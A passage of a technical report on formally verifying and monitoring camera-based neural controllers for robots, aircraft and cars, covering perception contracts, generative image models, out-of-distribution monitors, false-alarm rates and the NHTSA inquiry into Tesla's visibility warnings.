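A network's inclusion in this table doesn't mean the tools solved every problem about it. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, because a claim about a tiny range of images can be easy to prove even for a large network. The warehouse robot's camera produces 6.2 million numbers per frame, about five times the largest input in the competition.

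A builder using such a result should check what "proved" means for that tool. SobolBox, which came 12th, samples inputs and searches for violations near the extreme outputs. It can report that a claim holds when it has only failed to find a violation, and its developer acknowledges that these results aren't sound proofs. Even real proofs often assume exact arithmetic, but a network on a robot rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues warn that rounding can change the verdict on inputs very close to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

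### Object detectors

For a classifier, a robustness proof has to show that one label keeps a higher score than all the others. A claim about a detector is more complicated. To prove that the warehouse robot always reports a worker, a tool must show that, for every image in the range, at least one box around the worker scores above the threshold and remains after the step that keeps only the highest-scoring box in each overlapping group. If the robot relies on the worker's position, the tool must also prove a limit on how far the box can move.

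The 2026 competition included two benchmarks, with 72 and 39 problems, named after YOLO, a popular family of fast detectors. In the smaller set, which uses traffic-sign detectors, only two input numbers vary. Restricting the inputs makes proofs about detectors more feasible, but the result covers only that kind of change and would not cover, for example, a worker kneeling down.

### When the camera moves

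Independent changes to each pixel are a reasonable model of sensor noise but a poor model of a knocked camera mount. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) points out that a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel. If the camera turns just enough to shift the picture by one pixel, a pixel at the edge of a dark jacket against a white wall may change from almost black to almost white. To include that image, ε would have to be close to 1. The range would then contain nearly every possible picture, and no useful claim holds for all of them.

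The alternative is to let the camera angle vary instead of the pixels. If the camera can turn by up to 2 degrees, the images to be checked all depend on one number. A tool first calculates limits on each pixel's brightness as the angle changes, again using sloping lines, and then passes those limits through the network. Earlier methods of this kind moved the whole image at once. Estornell and colleagues divide the scene into objects that can move separately, so a proof can cover an arm that bends at two joints.

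### A stable answer can still be wrong

A robustness proof shows that a network's answers are consistent across similar images, but not that they are correct. A network that never reports anyone is locally robust everywhere. Similarly, if a detector misses a kneeling worker in the original image, a proof may show that it also misses the worker in every slightly brighter or darker version.

Even when the detector's answer for the original image is right, the proof covers only slightly altered versions of that image. It doesn't cover a new image, such as one of a worker in a different jacket. The results still help to compare detectors or to show that ordinary sensor noise is harmless, but they can't replace a representative test set.

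Local robustness can also be a stricter requirement than the system needs. Hsieh, Li and colleagues note in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* that a complete system may tolerate an occasional wrong answer, because the next images can correct it. For example, a vehicle in the middle of its lane doesn't leave the road after one bad estimate. This is a good reason to prove a property of the vehicle's movement, such as "the vehicle stays within two metres of the centre of its lane", which is also easy to specify.

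### From one image to the whole loop

The competition for single networks has a counterpart for complete control systems, which tests closed-loop behaviour (Sasaki, 2026). A proof about the closed loop needs a model of every part of it. Engineers have had good mathematical models of movement and control for decades, but no formula gives the image a camera will record in a real warehouse. Researchers have dealt with this in four main ways. Two replace vision with a summary of its errors, and two replace the camera with a model that generates images.

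### A Markov chain for taxiing aircraft

A confusion matrix is a table that shows how often a network gives each answer for each true state. For an aircraft that steers by camera along a taxiway, the states might be "left", "centre" and "right". If the network reports "left" for 50 of 1,000 test images taken at the centre, the corresponding entry is 5%.

Mitra and colleagues describe how researchers used such a table in a proof about an aircraft taxiing. The table gives the probability of each estimate, the controller turns the estimate into a steering command, and the equations of motion give the aircraft's next position. Together they form a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway. Because the table comes from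 a limited number of images, the researchers also calculated confidence intervals for the result.

In a simplified chain, each wrong estimate moves the aircraft one step towards the edge, a correct one returns it to the centre, and three wrong estimates in a row take it off the taxiway. If 5% of estimates are wrong and errors are independent, the aircraft has about a 1.2% chance of leaving the taxiway within 100 estimates.

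The calculation is exact, but real errors tend to come in runs. Suppose that each error persists to the next image with probability 0.8, while 5% of estimates are still wrong overall:

| | Independent errors | Persistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Three given estimates in a row are all wrong | 0.05³ = 0.000125 | 0.05 × 0.8² = 0.032 |
| The aircraft leaves the taxiway within 100 estimates | About 1.2% | About 50% |

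The confusion matrix is the same in both columns, so engineers cannot use it to tell which column applies. They can fix the model by adding a state that records whether the last estimate was wrong, but they then need test images in their original order to measure how long errors last. Mitra and colleagues note that many closed-loop methods treat each image separately, and they list modelling image sequences as future work.

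In follow-up work on the taxiing system, researchers used no probabilities. They allowed the network to make any error at any time, then calculated which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft safe. For the simplified aircraft, these are all the sequences without three wrong estimates in a row. This result holds whether or not errors are independent. Developers can use the condition as a requirement for the network, but someone still has to show that the network meets it.

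A single confusion matrix is too coarse for an object detector, because a detector that often misses people at 20 metres may rarely miss them at 3. Mitra and colleagues describe a version with separate tables for different distances, which its developers applied to a car approaching a pedestrian. The warehouse robot would also need separate tables for standing and kneeling workers.

### Perception contracts

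A perception contract replaces the vision component with a limit on its error. For each true state, it specifies the set of estimates that the vision component may produce. For the warehouse robot, a simple contract might be:

|reported distance − true distance| ≤ 0.15 metres, for every person within 6 metres.

The safety argument then has two separate steps, which are to show that the robot is safe as long as every estimate stays within the contract (correctness) and that the real vision component's estimates do stay within it (conformance).

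Correctness is easy to prove in this example. Without position errors, the robot needs 3.2 + 0.75 + 1.125 = 5.075 metres to stop for an approaching person. Suppose it starts to react when the reported distance falls to 5.3 metres. Under the contract, the true distance is then at least 5.15 metres, which is enough. The proof doesn't involve pixels or depend on how the detector works.

Mitra and colleagues stress that network verifiers can't prove conformance to a contract, because the contract relates the network's estimate to the true state of the world, which isn't an input to the network. Engineers have to measure conformance on images with known answers. If the network misses a worker, it reports no distance, which violates the contract completely.

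#### Lane keeping

Hsieh and colleagues built contracts for a simulated electric vehicle that finds its lane with a neural network called LaneNet. The lane was 4 metres wide, and the vehicle drove at 2.8 m/s. They divided its possible positions and headings into as many as 160 cells and treated each in two stages:

1. They used test images to find the network's typical estimate, including any consistent error to one side.
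2. They calculated how far an estimate could stray from that typical value before the steering could make the vehicle's tracking error grow.

The resulting contract is correct by design, and a separate program checked it together with the controller's actual code. The researchers then used at least 300 images per cell to measure how often LaneNet's estimates met the contract, a share they call precision. That many images gave them 90% confidence that the true precision was no more than 6.2 percentage points below the measured one.

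In the finest grid, precision was above 90% in several cells but close to zero around the middle of the lane. The low precision in the middle was harmless. It arose because the contract required the tracking error never to grow, and when a vehicle is almost perfectly centred, nearly any imprecision makes the error grow slightly. When the researchers required only that the error stay below a fixed limit, the problem disappeared. Precision remained low in two corners of the grid, where the vehicle was in unsafe states, near the edge and pointing outwards.

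Much the same pattern appeared in a simulated farm robot that drives between rows of corn or tobacco and hits the plants if it strays more than 38 centimetres from the middle.

Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading precision as a probability of safety, because the test images may not match the conditions the vehicle meets in use. Also, 90% is not very high for a single estimate. At the warehouse robot's 10 images a second, about one estimate a second would fall outside the contract, and the proof wouldn't apply at those moments.

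#### Automated landing

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, used contracts to find the lighting conditions in which a vision system could land an aircraft. The simulated aircraft started 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point at a height of 120 metres. A network found key points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turned them into the aircraft's position and direction. To be safe, the aircraft had to stay within a series of successively smaller boxes along the approach.

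The researchers varied the brightness of the surrounding light and the angle of the sun. Their algorithm learned a contract from sample images and calculated everywhere the aircraft could go under that contract. If any of those positions lay outside the boxes, it removed some of the light conditions, divided the starting positions into smaller groups and tried again.

After 12 rounds, the method found a set of light conditions for which it could prove the system correct. It had excluded most very dim and very bright conditions, as well as some of nearly normal brightness in which glare from the sun hid the runway markings. The system worked at the same sun angles in dimmer surroundings because the sun made up for the missing light.

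Conformance was 92.4% on about 40,000 samples. The target was 90%, with an allowance for sampling error. That allowance strictly requires samples that played no part in fitting the contract, but the algorithm fits the contract to the samples it counts. New simulations are therefore better evidence:

| Conditions | Runs | Runs that broke the safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Landing, within the proved light conditions | 30 | 0 |
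| Landing, in the removed light conditions | 10 | 8 |
| Drone race, within the proved conditions | 20 | 0 |
| Drone race, outside them | 20 | 19 |

In the landing runs within the proved conditions, 98.6% of the estimates met the contract. One run still left the region calculated in the proof, but it stayed within the safe boxes. For the drone, flying through a series of gates in varying fog and light, conformance on the original samples was only 72.4%.

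The algorithm clearly separated good conditions from bad ones. The proof of correctness covers only estimates within the contract, and some estimates fall outside it, so the safety claim is weaker than the word "proof" suggests. By the zero-failure rule, 30 safe landings are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

#### Reversing the contract

A robot in use has its estimate but not the true value, so it can't check directly whether it is meeting a contract. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) reverses the contract by using a network that takes an estimate and calculates a region that probably contains the true value.

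The method was tested on a real quadcopter that had to find a landing pad and switch off its motors within a box 10 centimetres wide and 5 centimetres high. On test data, the true position lay outside the calculated region less than 0.2% of the time. A controller that accounted for every position in the region landed the quadcopter safely, while one that used only the single estimate failed. The pad carried a printed marker similar to a QR code, which is much easier to recognise than a person. The guarantee is statistical and depends on new data resembling the training data.

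### Geometric models of the camera

Contracts rely on sample images because nobody has a formula for a real camera's pictures. In a simple artificial scene, such a formula exists. An ideal pinhole camera with a focal length of f pixels shows an object of height H at distance Z as

fH/Z pixels tall.

With f = 1,000, a worker 1.7 metres tall and 5.3 metres away appears about 321 pixels tall. A proof can use this relation to cover every distance between 5 and 6 metres, including those that no test image shows.

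Mitra and colleagues describe a landing system for which researchers rewrote the camera's geometry as a neural network and joined it to the network that flew the aircraft. A verifier could then analyse both as one network whose input was the aircraft's position. The images were black and white and only 16 by 16 pixels. In 2022, Hsieh and colleagues knew of no such closed-loop proof that used larger images.

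Another method uses a 3D scene made of triangles. It groups all the positions from which the camera would record exactly the same image, so it analyses each image only once. But even a small movement changes the image. At 5.3 metres, the worker's height changes by a pixel for roughly every 1.7 centimetres that the robot moves, and the other edges in the scene shift at different points. The largest scene in the study had 800 triangle edges and took about an hour to analyse. A later version, which handles many similar images together, is considerably faster.

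Estornell and colleagues, who move each object in the scene separately, handled colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. They tested three standard simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, controlling a pendulum and swinging a two-part arm. At the largest size, calculating the limits on the image took 4 to 26 seconds per time step, depending on the task. The limits on the robot's future position tended to be wider for larger images. They also widened with each step, most of all for the outer half of the arm. These limits are mathematically sound, but after enough steps they become too wide to be useful.

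These methods cover every image that the model can produce, so their results don't depend on which images are sampled. But the model has to describe the whole scene. A model of a warehouse with plastic wrap, worn floors and loose clothing would need far more than 800 edges, and a pinhole formula leaves out glare, blur and dirt on the lens.

### Learned image generators

A neural network, called a generator, can instead learn to produce the images from the robot's state and a few extra numbers, called latents, which account for differences between pictures taken from the same place. Researchers train it on pictures taken from known positions. Joining the generator to the vision network and the controller gives one large network with only a few inputs. A verifier can then check every state and every value of the latents within chosen ranges.

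Katz and colleagues did this for a taxiing aircraft in 2022, using a generative adversarial network (GAN). It generated greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels, with two latents to cover the variation between them. A GAN's latents have no physical meaning, so nobody can say whether a proof for all latents between −0.8 and 0.8 covers images of dusk or a wet runway.

#### World models for emergency braking

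In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) replaced the GAN with a small generator whose latents can have a physical meaning. The only latent in their colour model of a road, published in September 2026, is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. A proof for the whole range therefore covers every sun height the model can render.

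Their main example is a car that must stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. It starts up to 60 metres away at up to 30 m/s, and a network estimates the distance from images of 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers divided the possible starts into 10,000 cells and simulated thousands of starts in each cell to look for a crash. If they found none, they calculated limits on everywhere the car could go, and split the cell if those limits were too loose. They also worked backwards from a collision to find the states that could lead to it.

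| Image generator | Method | Cells proved safe | Cells with a crash | Undecided cells | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | Earlier method (2025) | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The new method settled every cell that the earlier one had left open. Working backwards provided most of the proofs, with 3,774 of the 6,536 for the greyscale system and 4,216 of the 4,677 for the colour one. Almost all the undecided colour cells are ones the researchers had not yet analysed. They estimate that completing the analysis would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

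Roughly 35% of cells have a crash, but most of these crashes are unavoidable however well the vision network performs. At the car's maximum braking of 7.93 m/s², about 32% of all possible starts are too fast and too close for any controller to avoid the obstacle.

The proofs also avoid the Markov chain's independence problem. They allow the latents to take any value at every time step, so they cover network errors caused by a low sun whether they occur once or throughout the approach.

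The colour generator has about 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million in an earlier GAN, but its images are closer to those from the CARLA driving simulator. On a standard similarity score, where identical images get 1, it scored 0.82 and the GAN 0.49. The proof is still two steps away from a real road, because the generator approximates a simulator that itself approximates reality.

Akinwande and colleagues also found a conflict between accuracy and provability. They compared vision networks by how many cells they could prove safe in 10 GPU-hours. They proved 120 cells safe for a small convolutional network, a conventional design for images, and 55 for a network of similar size based on attention, the mechanism behind most large AI models. They proved only 10 for a larger attention network, although its average distance error was 17 centimetres instead of 38. The convolutional network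 was the easiest to verify but less than half as accurate as the larger attention network.

#### How close is close enough?

In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume that for every real image, the generator can produce one that differs from it by at most ε. Under this assumption, a proof that allows for an extra error of ε in every generated image also covers the real ones.

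They combine this with random sampling. If a verifier proves safety for V out of N randomly chosen starting states, then with confidence 1 − δ, the probability that a new start is safe is at least

V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/2N).

If all 1,000 starts are proved safe, the formula gives a lower bound of 95.7% at 95% confidence. The zero-failure rule would give 99.7%. Each start is stronger evidence than an ordinary test run, because the proof covers every image the generator could produce along the way.

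The assumption about ε is the weak point because it covers every possible real image, including those from conditions nobody has photographed. Ma and colleagues say that in practice it requires enough training data and a sufficiently flexible generator. Both make the assumption more plausible, but neither provides a value for ε. Engineers can compare the generator with new photographs. A bad match would disprove the assumption for a given ε, but good matches would not prove it for conditions missing from those photographs, such as a worker under emergency lighting.

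### What every proof depends on

All four ways of treating the closed loop prove that if certain conditions hold, the robot is safe. A geometric model or a learned generator has to produce the images that the real camera will record. A confusion matrix or a contract has to come from data that represent the robot's actual work. The light, weather and people also have to stay within the limits stated for the environment. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their contracts hold only while the conditions of use match those of the samples.

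The proofs also assume that the robot itself stays the same. Mitra and colleagues point out that developers keep retraining their networks and that carrying a proof over from one version to the next is still an open problem.

Critics can fairly say that the proof leaves the hard part, showing that the vision system meets its contract, to testing. The warehouse robot's correctness proof took a few lines, but showing by testing that contract violations endanger people in fewer than one in 20 million encounters would still take 60 million encounters without such a violation. The landing system's 92.4% is far below that level. The proof also does not make the kneeling worker any easier to detect.

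Defenders reply that a proof's conditions can at least be stated and checked. Hsieh and colleagues use their maps of precision to show where a vision system is fragile, which helps engineers improve it or restrict where the vehicle may drive. Li and colleagues replaced a vague worry about bad light with a specific set of sun angles and brightness levels, and most of their runs outside that set failed. The results of ordinary road tests also depend on the test conditions, but often nobody records them.

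This reply is convincing for conditions that engineers can measure, such as brightness or position error, but much weaker for the claim that a generator can imitate every real image. Contracts also divide the work. If the warehouse team retrains the detector, the proof about braking remains valid and the team only has to retest conformance. If the team changes the brakes, it has to repeat the proof, but it can keep the measurements of the detector as long as the robot still sees people from similar positions. Neither step detects when a condition stops holding during a shift, so the robot has to check for that while it works.

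## Detecting in operation that vision cannot be trusted

The warehouse robot's braking proof holds only while the reported distance to a person is within 0.15 metres of the true one. If dust settles on the lens during a shift, the error may grow beyond that limit. A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the vision component's output can still be trusted.

A monitor has to detect early enough that vision cannot be trusted, and trigger a safe response. For the warehouse robot, the worst case is a camera that goes blind just as a worker comes within 5.3 metres. That distance allows 0.5 seconds, or five images, for everything that happens before the brakes act, so the monitor has to raise the alarm within that time. Every further 0.1 seconds adds 0.31 metres to the distance the robot needs. Gradual changes, such as dirt building up, leave more time, but the alarm still has to come before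 the detector starts to miss people.

### Checks on the image itself

The simplest monitors measure an image before the detector uses it. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built one for a system that finds the runway as an aircraft lands. It calculates four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. The researchers calculated the same properties for all the training images and set limits that exclude the most extreme values, such as the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects a new image if any property falls outside its limits.

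Such checks can detect darkness and glare, but they fail when a disturbance leaves the measured properties looking normal. Under a medium-strength frosted blur, the detector was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the monitor caught fewer than one in six of these errors. The monitor would also accept a sharp, well-lit image in which the detector misses a kneeling worker.

Engineers can also write the checks by hand, as rules in a programming language such as the Vision Safety Language (ViSaL), which was designed with farm robots in mind. Each rule uses one or more simple vision algorithms to measure quality at a particular point between the camera and the final output. A rule for a weeding robot might reject an image if more than a tenth of its pixels are completely white, which suggests low sun. Another might detect a frozen camera by checking whether successive images are identical, since sensor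 noise makes any two images from a working camera differ slightly.

ViSaL produces code in a restricted form of a general-purpose language, which limits what can go wrong in the monitor. Certifiers have to review the rules, so their readability was also studied. In an experiment with a YOLO detector, the rules improved overall performance and reliability. But a rule covers only a problem that someone has thought of, and a limit that suits bare soil at noon may reject good images of wet leaves.

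### Measuring how unusual an image is

An out-of-distribution detector estimates whether an image is unlike those the model was trained on. Many such detectors use features, the numbers that a neural network calculates from an image just before its final answer. A common method measures how far the features are from those of the training images, using the Mahalanobis distance:

D(x) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

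Here z is the list of features for image x, μ_c is the average list for training images of class c, and Σ describes how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together. The monitor raises an alarm if D(x) is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently with variances of 1 and 0.25, and their averages for people are 4 and 2. An image with features 7 and 2 scores 3²/1 = 9. An image with features 5 and 4 is closer to the average in ordinary distance, but it scores 1²/1 + 2²/0.25 = 17, because the second feature rarely varies that much.

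The method fails if the network has never learned the features that make an image unusual. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. Similarly, a worker in a padded freezer suit might produce much the same features as a wrapped pallet.

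For larger networks, Li and colleagues used only the most informative combinations of features, which raised the score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unusual images to find those combinations, and the best combinations for one kind of unusual image made detection worse for other kinds. A robot builder doesn't know in advance which kind the robot will meet.

This also makes it hard to measure how well such a monitor works. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that developers can measure its false-alarm rate on normal data, but not its catch rate, because nobody has a representative collection of everything outside the intended use. A check for one known condition is easier to quantify. In the paper's example, a car component is meant only for Germany, and half of its use outside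 the intended conditions happens abroad. A location check that detects 99% of use abroad therefore catches 49.5% of all use outside the intended conditions.

### The model's own uncertainty

A classifier normally gives each class a probability, and the simplest uncertainty monitor raises an alarm when the highest probability is low. Other methods compare the answers of several networks, or of one network run repeatedly with random parts switched off. Wide disagreement suggests that the answers are unreliable.

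These monitors fail when the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. A network trained only on cats and dogs has to divide its probability between those two classes, so it may label an aeroplane "cat" with high confidence. The monitors can also raise an alarm when an image is familiar but ambiguous.

For a person detector, a complete miss is harder to catch than a wrong label. A detector might report only people who score above 0.5. If a kneeling worker scores 0.35, the monitor can still treat the worker as a possible person and slow the robot, but if the worker scores 0.02, the monitor can't distinguish the worker from an empty patch of floor.

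Other monitors check the model's internal features for signs of failure. Dario and colleagues recorded the features behind the detector's correct detections, grouped similar ones and enclosed each group in the smallest box that would hold it. A new detection is suspect if its features fall outside all the boxes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the features that a landing model relies on are present. If they are missing, the system should discard the model's estimate, even if the image looks normal and the model's confidence is high. The proposal responds to guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which calls for monitoring a model's internal picture of the situation as well as its inputs and outputs.

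### Looking for contradictions

A monitor can also compare the vision output with earlier outputs, other sensors or the laws of geometry. A worker who disappears from an open aisle between two images, or an object whose label keeps changing, suggests an error. Such a check could have raised an alarm several seconds before the Tempe crash. But it will miss a worker whom the detector misses in every image, because the outputs are then consistent.

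A second sensor can reveal such a miss. If the laser scanner measures an object at 3 metres where the camera reports clear floor, one of them is wrong, and the robot should assume the object is there. The comparison fails if a rack hides the worker from both sensors. It also produces false alarms if the sensors are slightly misaligned or measure at different times.

A person's distance from the camera limits how tall they can appear in the image. In the previous section's pinhole example, a box 321 pixels tall would fit a worker 5.3 metres away. At 10 metres, the same box would mean a person 3.2 metres tall, so either the distance or the box must be wrong. However, a rule that deletes any "person" shorter than 1.5 metres would also delete a correctly detected kneeling worker, whose box at 5.3 metres might be only 189 pixels tall. The robot should therefore keep detections of implausible size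 and act more cautiously.

### Asking a large model

A large vision-language model takes an image and a written question and produces a written answer. A builder could ask it whether anything in an aisle might confuse a robot that has to avoid people. The answer might mention a mirror, a life-size poster of a worker, or someone lying under a tarpaulin. Nobody has to list these cases in advance, which is the main advantage over hand-written rules.

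Such a model may be too slow. If an answer takes 2 seconds, the robot and a worker walking towards it come 6.2 metres closer, which is more than the 5.3 metres available. The model is therefore better suited to conditions that last, such as a newly installed mirror, while faster checks handle glare and frozen images. Its answers may also change with the wording of the question. A general model may also flag strange-looking scenes that the detector handles easily and miss ordinary-looking ones where the detector fails.

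### Unusual images and wrong answers

The last problem applies to every monitor that looks for unusual inputs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a monitor should catch the model's errors, and that how unusual an image is is a poor proxy for whether the model gets it wrong. A model can handle some unusual images correctly, so rejecting them stops the robot unnecessarily. It can also fail on familiar images, which this kind of monitor will accept.

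They add that nobody can say exactly when an image becomes out of distribution. When they brightened a set of photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%, but no step was clearly the first to count as out of distribution. Anyone with the correct labels can still tell which answers are wrong.

To test the argument, the researchers simulated a perfect detector of unusual images. They used three standard image collections as the familiar data and paired each with nine unusual sets: three with new kinds of object, three with blur or similar changes, and three with deliberate attacks. With two networks, this gave 54 tests. Because the researchers knew which images were unusual, they could reject exactly those and count the network's remaining errors.

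Even a perfect detector of unusual images missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests with new kinds of object. These should be the easiest tests, because the network can't name new objects correctly, so every rejection of one is justified. With blur and similar changes or attacks, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. Six real monitors ranked differently for finding unusual images than for finding errors.

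The 7% may even be too favourable to such detectors, because it depends on how many unusual images the test contains. Suppose a robot records 10,000 images, of which 100 are unusual, and the model is wrong on all 100 of these and on 2% of the other 9,900, which adds 198 errors. A perfect detector of unusual images would catch only 100 of the 298 errors, or about a third.

Developers usually fit a monitor to all the training images, including those the network gets wrong, so the monitor learns to accept some errors. Guérin and colleagues also found that leaving out the images the network gets wrong raised the share of errors one monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of its alarms that were justified.

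Later work has largely accepted the argument. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set alarm thresholds, evaluates monitors by the errors they reject. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) notes that several recent studies found that methods tuned for unusual inputs are generally worse at detecting failures.

One reply comes from safety engineering, where Hodge and colleagues note that safety guarantees can't be assumed to hold outside the operating domain. If the warehouse robot strays into the snowy yard, an alarm is justified even if the detector finds everyone there, because nobody has evidence that it will keep doing so. This argument is convincing for conditions the builder has deliberately excluded, but it is a weaker defence of a monitor that rejects ordinary warehouse images on which the detector works well.

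### Three monitors on a landing aircraft

Another reply, from Dario and colleagues, who include Guérin, is to use several kinds of monitor but judge all of them by the errors they catch. They tested three on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the detector had not seen in training. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the intended approach, another checked the four image properties, and the third compared internal features with those of correct detections. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images under a strict rule for how closely its box had to match the runway.

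| Monitor | Wrong results rejected (% of all images) | Correct results rejected (% of all images) | Share of rejections that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal features | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, more than any one alone. But the detector was wrong on 20% of the images, so 20% of random rejections would have been justified, and the first two monitors did barely better than that on this test. The combined monitors rejected 41% of all images, and the detector was still wrong on 18% of the rest. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct results for use in a safety-critical system.

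The image-property monitor was much more useful on deliberately damaged images. With the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images. The image-property monitor rejected every image, while the internal-feature monitor caught only about 6% of the errors. Heavy noise apparently disturbs the features that the internal-feature monitor relies on, which is a good reason to check an image before using it. But in the thickest fog, the image-property monitor also rejected nearly all of the 71% of images that the detector got right.

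The test treated each image independently, so these results show how well the monitors judge single images, but not how long an aircraft would fly on a wrong estimate before an alarm.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a much better monitor can produce mostly false alarms, because bad images are rare. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the warehouse robot's images is bad, and that the monitor raises an alarm on 95% of bad images and 5% of good ones. For 100,000 images, the result is:

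| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad images | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 good images | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, are correct. At 10 images a second, the monitor raises a false alarm every two seconds. The robot needs 1.5 seconds to stop from full speed, so if it stopped at every alarm it would hardly move.

The landing results would also look worse if the detector made few errors. The internal-feature monitor caught about 20% of wrong results and rejected about 8% of correct ones. If the detector were wrong on only one image in 1,000, about 0.2% of the monitor's alarms would be justified, instead of 38%.

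An eight-hour shift produces 288,000 images. The monitor's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.00035% to limit the warehouse robot to one false alarm per shift. A higher alarm threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also let more bad images through.

### Filtering over time

A common remedy is to respond only after several alarms in a row. The table shows the average time between false stops when 5% of good images trigger an alarm. The last column is for the case where a false alarm has an 80% chance of continuing in the next image.

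| Alarms required in a row | Added delay | Added distance | Time between false stops, independent alarms | Time between false stops, persistent alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 2 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 0.62 m | 14 minutes | 16 seconds |
| 5 | 0.4 s | 1.24 m | 94 hours | 24 seconds |
| 10 | 0.9 s | 2.79 m | about 34,000 years | 75 seconds |

If false alarms are independent, waiting for five images almost eliminates them, and the robot travels 1.24 metres while it waits. But false alarms often have a lasting cause, such as shiny plastic wrap that stays in view as the robot approaches. Waiting then helps little, and even with ten images the robot still makes a false stop every 75 seconds. Developers have to remove the cause, for example by including images of plastic wrap in the data that define what is normal.

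Filtering also makes the monitor miss short disturbances. If flickering lamps spoil two images at a time, a rule that requires three alarms never triggers. Even in a longer disturbance, a monitor that catches 95% of bad images will flag all of the first three only 86% of the time, if its misses are independent.

The builder should therefore measure detection delay from when the image becomes bad to when the robot responds, and report the slow cases as well as the average. The monitor could average 0.3 seconds, which is within the warehouse robot's limit, and still take 2 seconds in low sun.

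### What the robot does after an alarm

Stopping is a suitable response for the warehouse robot, but a less drastic one makes false alarms less disruptive. If the detector normally shrinks the laser scanner's protective field for pallets, the monitor can restore the full field. A false alarm then makes the robot stop 5.3 metres from a pallet instead of 2.1, while people keep the scanner's full protection.

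If the robot depends on the camera alone, it can slow down before resorting to a stop. For example, if tests have shown that the detector reliably finds people only within 3 metres in dim light, the separation formula limits the robot to 0.8 m/s. A frozen camera provides no reliable distance, so the robot has to stop. It also needs a rule for restarting, because if it starts again as soon as one image looks normal, it may drive towards a worker who has come to clean the lens.

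A drone in the air has no such simple option, and each alternative depends on something that may also have failed:

| Response | What it requires | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | A position estimate that doesn't depend on the failed camera | The drone drifts into a wall, or the battery runs out |
| Climb | Free space above | The drone is indoors, under trees or below a bridge |
| Fly back along the same route | Satellite navigation or another way to follow the route | Something has moved into the way |
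| Land immediately | Clear ground below | People are underneath, and the camera can't detect them |

The designer has to choose a response for each phase of the flight and reserve enough battery to carry it out. A false alarm can also be dangerous, because it may trigger an emergency landing, which carries its own risk.

A robot can also continue with a larger safety margin. The quadcopter of Sun and colleagues, described in the previous section, landed safely by allowing for every pad position consistent with its camera's estimate. However, a motion-capture system in the room measured the quadcopter's position and speed. The experiment therefore supports continuing when a camera is inaccurate, but not when a drone loses the camera it needs to stay in place.

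Hodge and colleagues want developers to decide before deployment how to respond immediately to an alert, how to assess its impact, and how to correct its cause. The warehouse robot might slow down at each alert, but if alerts recur at the same loading door, someone should fit a curtain or retrain the detector.

### The inquiry into Tesla's visibility warnings

Some systems rely on a person as the fallback. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes the car, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating whether FSD detects poor visibility and warns drivers in time.

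Tesla began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021 and added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. In October 2024, after four crashes, NHTSA opened an inquiry into collisions involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in reduced visibility. By March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

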